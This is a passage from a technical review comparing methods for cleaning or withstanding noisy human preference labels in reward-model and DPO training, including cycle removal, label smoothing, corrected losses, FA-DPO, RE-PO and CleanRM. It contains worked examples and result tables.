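The exception is *Aligning with Logic*, in which Liu and colleagues tested a method called REPAIR on OpenAI's summary comparisons. They randomly reversed 10% of the 14,800 training labels, which is close to the ideal case for REPAIR because it relies on errors being independent. REPAIR scores each summary by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the summaries by score and replaces the original labels with all the comparisons the ranking implies.

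REPAIR omits the label for a pair when the evidence is too ambiguous to order the two responses. In the four-response example, A ties with B and C ties with D, so it would keep only the four labels that put A and B above C and D, with "D beats A" corrected to "A beats D". In a simple cycle of three, all the responses tie, so no labels remain.

The authors then trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on each version of the data and tested it on 200 examples.

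| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Samples of five without a cycle | Same choice after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Labels with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Labels after REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

REPAIR made the trained judge more consistent but no more accurate. It also more than doubled the number of labels, so part of the gain in consistency may come from the extra data. None of these models was trained on the original labels without the added reversals, so the results don't show how much harm the reversals did. If the 10% random noise hardly affected accuracy, REPAIR had little room to improve it. A test set of 200 examples is also too small to detect a modest benefit.

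The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how many human errors can be found by looking for cycles. Before the reversals, 1.6% of five-summary samples contained a cycle, and afterwards 12.4% did. If cycles increase in proportion to errors, independent errors at a rate of only 1.4% would produce as many cycles as the original labels contained. Agreement between labellers in early RLHF studies corresponds to much higher error rates, of 15–28%.

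The sparsity of the comparisons can't explain the gap, because the deliberate reversals had to create cycles among the same comparisons. More likely, the labellers' mistakes and disagreements mainly involved summaries of similar quality or followed a shared criterion. Either pattern would leave few contradictions for a cleaning method to find.

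## Experiments with noise-robust training, and how the two approaches compare

Human preference labels contain few contradictions, so a method that looks for cycles misses most of their errors. Noise-robust training can use any label, including one on a pair whose responses appear in no other pair. Recent experiments report large gains from noise-robust training, though often on errors the experimenters had added in a form the method could detect. The two approaches also overlap, because a reward model that gives each response a single score already enforces transitivity.

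### Changing the loss

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful. Write $\ell(\text{label})$ for the ordinary loss on a pair and $\ell(\text{reverse})$ for the loss if the label were the other way round. With an assumed error rate of $e$, the smoothed loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-e)\,\ell(\text{label})+e\,\ell(\text{reverse}).$$

This is the soft target described earlier, with the same weight for every pair. It keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident, because the loss on a single pair is lowest when the chosen response's probability of winning is $1-e$. At $e=0.2$, this corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39.

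But smoothing doesn't undo the errors. Suppose A truly scores two points above B, so careful labellers choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of labels are reversed, only 73% favour A. Ordinary training then learns a gap of 0.99, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.56.

The unbiased corrected loss subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{label})-e\,\ell(\text{reverse})}{1-2e}.$$

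At $e=0.2$ this is $\big(0.8\,\ell(\text{label})-0.2\,\ell(\text{reverse})\big)/0.6$. At a gap of 2, a correct label has a loss of −0.54 and a reversed label has a loss of 2.79. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average loss is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. With enough data, training therefore recovers the true gap of 2. However, the developer has to know the error rate. The loss on an isolated pair also keeps falling as the gap grows, so a large network can widen that gap without limit.

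A third option puts the error rate $e$ inside the logarithm. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log\big((1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)\big)$. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss with a separate error rate for each pair, in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but all of these losses still apply to it because it gives each response an implicit reward. That reward is based on how much more likely the trained model is to write the response than the original model was.

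The table compares the four losses at an error rate of 20%. The last two columns show how strongly one label pulls on the gap when the model's gap already equals the true value of 2. A negative pull shifts the gap against the response that the label favours.

| Loss | Gap learned from many labels | Pull of a label that agrees with the model | Pull of a label that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
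| Label smoothing | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Corrected | 2.00 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Flipping-aware | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The corrected and flipping-aware losses have the same target, but a label that disagrees with the model has more influence under the corrected loss than in ordinary training, and only about a quarter as much under the flipping-aware loss. The corrected loss is therefore likely to give noisier results when data are limited.

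### Uniform flips

If every label has the same chance of being reversed, training with any of the four losses still gives the better response a higher reward. With unlimited data, all four would produce the same ranking, so uniform flips are mainly harmful when data are scarce or when a network memorises individual labels.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar result for a family of losses that includes DPO's. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters that call for opposite answers. If the clusters are well separated, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new prompts until the flip rate comes close to one half. With more data, this holds for flip rates even closer to one half, and going from 100 examples to 10,000 shrinks the gap about sevenfold. When the clusters overlap more, the same accuracy takes many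 more examples.

The analysis also covers noise that falls mostly on near-ties. A labeller chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\omega)$, where a higher $\omega$ means more uncertainty. With a gap of 2, the better response wins 88% of the time at $\omega=1$ and 73% at $\omega=2$. The guarantees also hold in this case, with small adjustments.

In practice, training can be more sensitive to label noise than the theory suggests. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that flipping another 10% of labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%.

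### Flips that depend on the pair

Label errors do more harm when they are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. If labellers get one kind wrong more than half the time, a reward model trained in the ordinary way learns to rank those pairs incorrectly, and more data only reinforces the mistake.

Xu and colleagues introduced errors of this kind by using a randomly initialised model to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length. They reversed the label whenever this probability exceeded 80%, and adjusted the model so that 10–40% of labels were reversed. The flipping-aware method then had to learn the pattern using only the lengths of the two responses.

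The table shows the accuracy of a small language model, Pythia-1B, on test labels without planted errors. UltraFeedback's preferences come from a language model's ratings. HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, is an easy test because its chosen and rejected responses come from visibly different sources.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
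|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Label smoothing made little difference. The corrected loss helped when 20% of labels were flipped but hurt at 40%, perhaps because the formula then divides by 0.2, which magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and real noise. FA-DPO did far better than either and had a similar advantage with larger models. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B reached 78.9% accuracy on UltraFeedback with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

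FA-DPO's accuracy was slightly higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. That would be strange for ordinary noise, but these flips followed a fixed rule, so the method could reverse them once it had learned which pairs were above the threshold. Its predicted flip probabilities had a 0.94 correlation with the real ones. Human errors are unlikely to follow a rule this closely, so the gains are best read as an upper limit.

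The rows without planted flips are a more realistic test. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.9 points more accurate than DPO, but its responses were no better. When a language model compared each method's responses with the original model's, FA-DPO had a win rate of 66.9% and DPO had 67.0%.

### Shared bias

None of these losses can correct a preference that most labellers share. Suppose the better response is the shorter one in a third of pairs, and labellers wrongly choose the longer one in 60% of those. They make no other mistakes, so 20% of all labels are wrong. A developer who knows this figure and uses the corrected loss with $e=0.2$ makes matters worse. In the affected pairs, 40% of labels favour the better response, and the correction turns this into

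$$\frac{0.4-0.2}{0.6}=33\%.$$

The average error rate was right, but the errors weren't spread evenly, so the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Estimating a separate error rate for each pair doesn't necessarily help when labellers favour long responses. FA-DPO's length features are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, neither of which shows whether the labeller chose the longer one. The method could in principle learn to ignore all pairs with a large difference in length, but it estimates errors from disagreement between the labels and the model, and there is little disagreement if both favour long responses.

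### Flipping or dropping labels that an ensemble rejects

A developer can also check each label against several reward models. Let $\bar g$ be the average gap across $M$ models:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r_m(\text{chosen})-r_m(\text{rejected})\big).$$

A strongly negative gap suggests that the label is wrong. If labellers err 20% of the time and the ensemble's probabilities are accurate, a label is more likely wrong than right only when the ensemble gives the chosen response less than a 20% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap below −1.39. The developer can flip labels below this threshold and drop those near it, where the evidence is about even.

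The models in the ensemble should not be trained on the labels they are used to check. A large network can memorise the label on an isolated pair, and its prediction will then match that label even if the label is wrong. One solution is to train each model on part of the data and use it only on the rest. Another is to use existing reward models, as Yeh and colleagues did when they cleaned HH-RLHF. With either solution, the ensemble will miss a wrong label if its members share the labeller's bias.

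### Estimating reliability during training

RE-PO replaces the ensemble's fixed threshold with a probability that depends on who gave the label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each labeller $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from that person is right. If the model being trained gives the label a probability of $p$, the posterior probability that the label is right is

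$$w=\frac{\eta_k\,p}{\eta_k\,p+(1-\eta_k)(1-p)}.$$

Training uses $w$ as a soft target, then updates $\eta_k$ to the average of $w$ over labeller $k$'s labels. This is the Dawid–Skene method with the model's predictions in place of other people's labels for the same pair. It has the same likelihood as Crowd-BT, which also learns a reliability for each labeller, but here a language model supplies the scores.

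Suppose the model has a gap of 2 in favour of A and a labeller chooses B. If the labeller is right 90% of the time, the label has a 55% chance of being right. The chance falls to 35% at a reliability of 80%, and to 17% at 60%. At 80%, the pull on the gap is the same as in the flipping-aware row of the table above, because the two methods maximise the same likelihood. They differ in whether they assign the error rate to the labeller or to the pair.

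RE-PO can learn a labeller's reliability even if nobody else labelled the same pairs, which methods based on agreement between labellers can't do, but it depends on the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match true preferences exactly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

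The first test used UltraFeedback prompts, with no planted errors and no record of who gave each label, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses with reference answers. Hölder-DPO uses a loss that ignores extreme outliers.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
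| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Adding RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate for all four tested training algorithms on both models, by 3.4 points on average. Label smoothing raised it by 0.1 points on average, although it beat RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons.

The largest gain, 7.0 points, is probably optimistic. It came from a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1, the settings with the best adjusted win rate on the same benchmark. Other settings gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points.

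The most relevant test for human labels used MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 identified people. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3. The experiments don't include a version with a single reliability shared by all labellers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving each labeller a separate one.

Cao and colleagues did plant errors in a separate check of the reliability estimates. They made two copies of UltraFeedback to represent two labellers and added increasing amounts of noise to one. The estimates closely tracked each copy's agreement with GPT-4o. But the planted errors were independent, so the check doesn't cover labellers who share a bias.

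Huang, Zong and colleagues introduce RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Before training, the method takes several people's labels for each pair and alternates between inferring the true preference and updating its estimate of each person's reliability. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. Huang and colleagues report better results than widely used baselines. Weighting by consensus is sensible when labellers disagree out of carelessness. But when they disagree because their tastes differ, RGPO gives less weight to the pairs that show those differences. When they share a bias, it gives the most weight to pairs on which the bias made them unanimous.

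### Dropping labels that don't fit their neighbours

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues' work on optimal transport, is meant for labels on single responses, such as good or bad. Its "consistency" means that similar responses should have similar labels, which is unrelated to logical constraints. A response labelled bad looks suspicious if the responses most like it are labelled good.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two sets of items. SelectiveRM matches observed labels to the reward model's predictions, where the cost of matching response $i$'s label $y_i$ to the prediction $\hat y_j$ for response $j$ is

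$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(y_i,\hat y_j).$$

Here $z_i$ is a list of numbers representing the content of response $i$. A match is good if the responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels, but partial transport matches only a share $\kappa$ of the total. The labels with the worst matches drop out, and the reward model trains on the rest. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, $\kappa$ should be about 0.8. The method sets $\kappa$ using Cleanlab, the program that produced the doubtful 38.97% estimate for HH-RLHF.

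Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured how well the reward models predicted the original labels. The measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method reached 0.28, 0.46 and 0.75, so other methods achieved most of the same improvement.

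Similarity between responses contributed little. A version that ignored similarity and only dropped labels to which the reward model assigned low probability achieved 83–87% of the full method's gain on each dataset, so the method works mainly by dropping these labels. Pan and colleagues note that it may fail when the noise is systematic and resembles real preferences, as when annotators share a liking for long responses.

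### Using a few clean labels

Error rates that vary from one response to the next generally can't be recovered from noisy labels alone. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore assume that the developer has a small set of trusted labels. A network predicts two error rates for each response: $\mu$, the chance that a truly good response is labelled bad, and $\nu$, the chance that a truly bad one is labelled good. The loss for a response labelled good is then

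$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(\text{good})-\mu\,\ell(\text{bad})}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu=\nu=0.2$, this is the corrected loss from earlier.

To learn the error rates $\mu$ and $\nu$, CleanRM converts each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, $(y-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$, where $y$ is 1 for good and 0 for bad. If both rates are 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33, and these estimates match the true labels on average. Optimal transport compares the estimates with the clean labels on similar responses, and training adjusts the error rates to reduce the difference.

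In the experiments, 5% of the training labels stayed clean. The others were flipped with a probability that depended on another reward model's prediction for the response, so some responses were mislabelled much more often than others. The table gives $R^2$ on clean test labels. TrainRef is the strongest competing method that also uses clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
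|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, ordinary training did worse than predicting the average for every response. Using a single error rate for all responses recovered only a quarter to a half of CleanRM's gain, which supports estimating errors separately for each response. CleanRM beats TrainRef by 0.013 to 0.052, a fairer comparison than the one with SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels.

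The clean set can be small. In a separate test on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the usual clean labels. This result may be harder to achieve in a new field, because the response representations in both papers' main experiments came from an existing reward model, which had probably already learned to separate good responses from bad ones.

Of these methods, only CleanRM has a clear way to correct a shared bias. If most labellers favour long answers and the people who supply the clean labels don't, the network can learn that a "good" label on a long answer is less reliable. The experiments don't test this, and the *CleanRM* paper leaves preference labels on pairs of responses to future work.

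### Transitivity is already built in

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, so ordinary Bradley–Terry training imposes transitivity as a hard constraint. DPO does the same through its implicit reward. Removing cycles from the labels before training therefore partly duplicates what training already does.

In the four-response example, every label fits the order A, B, C, D except "D beats A". A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B the same score and C and D a lower one. If $s$ is the gap between the two scores, A's expected number of wins is one half against B plus $\sigma(s)$ against each of C and D. Setting this equal to A's actual two wins gives

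$$0.5+2\,\sigma(s)=2,\qquad \sigma(s)=0.75,\qquad s=\ln 3\approx 1.10.$$

The fitted model gives A a 75% chance of beating D, so it reverses the wrong label without any search for contradictions. The network can't memorise the error either, because no set of scores satisfies all six labels. It could fit a wrong label on an isolated pair perfectly, so noise-robust training is most useful for these pairs, which logical constraints can't check.

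The minimum feedback arc set recovers more here because it also separates A from B and C from D, which the Bradley–Terry fit leaves tied. At an error rate of 20%, the feedback arc set order ranks each of those pairs correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Since this pattern occurs on 21% of four-response prompts, resolving its ties raises the overall share of correctly ordered pairs by about one percentage point. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a neural reward model can break the ties using what it has learned from other prompts.

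The advantage grows with the number of responses if every pair has the same error rate. When labellers compare all pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their number of wins. With ten responses and 20% errors, neighbours in the true order differ by 0.6 expected wins, while chance moves each total by about 1.2. A response therefore tends to be ranked about two places from its true position, or six or seven places with 100 responses. Braverman and Mossel showed that the average displacement in the order with the fewest contradictions stays bounded however many responses there are.

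This advantage disappears if errors fall mainly on near-ties, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Fitting scores is then the maximum-likelihood method, and counting contradictions discards information. Human labellers probably slip occasionally on easy pairs and make many more errors on close ones.

### What explicit constraints could add

Consistency constraints may have an advantage in estimating labeller reliability. Ordinary training gives every label equal weight, whereas inference on a factor graph can use preference cycles to identify a careless labeller. RE-PO also estimates reliability during training, without needing cycles, but it relies on the reward model's own predictions, so a labeller who disagrees with a biased model looks unreliable. Evidence from cycles doesn't depend on the model's predictions, though it can also favour labellers who share a consistent bias.

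Constraints across prompts offer more than constraints within one prompt. Giving each response a single score already prevents cycles among answers to the same prompt, but the reward model can still favour contradictory claims on different prompts, as in the earlier medicine example. Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor any of the noise-robust losses prevents this. For factual questions, constraints between claims could therefore find errors that the reward model would learn in ordinary training.

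Explicit constraints can also show which labels are uncertain. If A, B and C form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores, just as it would for three equally good responses. But the posterior label probabilities mark all three labels as doubtful, so the developer knows to get a second opinion on them.

These benefits require more labels per prompt. Comparing every pair of four responses takes six labels, which the developer could instead use on six different prompts. The reward model may well learn more from this wider coverage than from repeated checks on one prompt, especially if the labels are fairly accurate.

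### The approaches side by side

The table's entries for shared errors and true cycles follow from how the methods work. None of the training experiments above planted a bias, such as always choosing the longer response, or included true cycles.

| Approach | Main assumption | Data needed | Independent errors | Shared errors | True cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | One score per response | Any pairs | Narrows gaps; can memorise errors on isolated pairs | Learns them | Pulls the scores together |
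| Label smoothing | Every label is equally doubtful | Any pairs | Limits overconfidence | Learns them | Pulls the scores together |
| Corrected loss | One known error rate | Any pairs, plus the error rate | Restores gaps on average | Can amplify them | Can't represent them |
| Ensemble flipping | The models' errors differ from the labellers' | Any pairs, plus several reward models | Finds clear errors | Keeps those the models share | May reverse correct labels |
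| RE-PO and RGPO | Labellers err independently | Labeller identities; several labels per pair for RGPO | Reduces the weight of careless labellers | Trusts labellers who share a bias | May treat correct labels as errors |
| SelectiveRM | Wrong labels stand out from similar responses | Labels on single responses | Drops surprising labels | Keeps those that form a pattern | Doesn't apply |
| CleanRM | The trusted labels are right and representative | Labels on single responses, a few of them clean | Estimates and corrects them | Could correct them if the clean labels lack the bias | Doesn't apply |
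| Logical constraints | The constraints hold and errors are independent | Linked comparisons or claims | Finds errors between distant responses | Misses those that fit a ranking | Hard constraints reverse correct labels; soft ones may keep them |

A soft constraint that preserves a true cycle would help the developer only if the reward model also took both responses as input together.

### No direct comparison

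No published experiment appears to compare the two approaches on the same human labels. The studies of RE-PO, FA-DPO, SelectiveRM and CleanRM don't include a method that searches for cycles, and the cycle-removal studies in the previous section don't include label smoothing, a corrected loss or estimated reliabilities.

The closest evidence comes from *Voting with the Graph*, where dropping contradictory labels beat plain win rates by about 1.2 points. When every pair has a label, win rates rank responses in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit, so the comparison roughly tests how much explicit constraints add to the transitivity already built into scores. But an AI judge produced the labels, and another AI model measured the result.

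A fair test would need at least four responses per prompt, pairwise labels that record who gave them, and a separate test set with trusted labels. Researchers could flip labels uniformly at random in one copy of the training data and give annotators in another copy a shared bias towards longer responses, then train the same reward model on each copy with each method. If explicit constraints raised accuracy from 75% to 76%, researchers would need about 29,000 trusted pairs per method to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if they tested every method on the same pairs.
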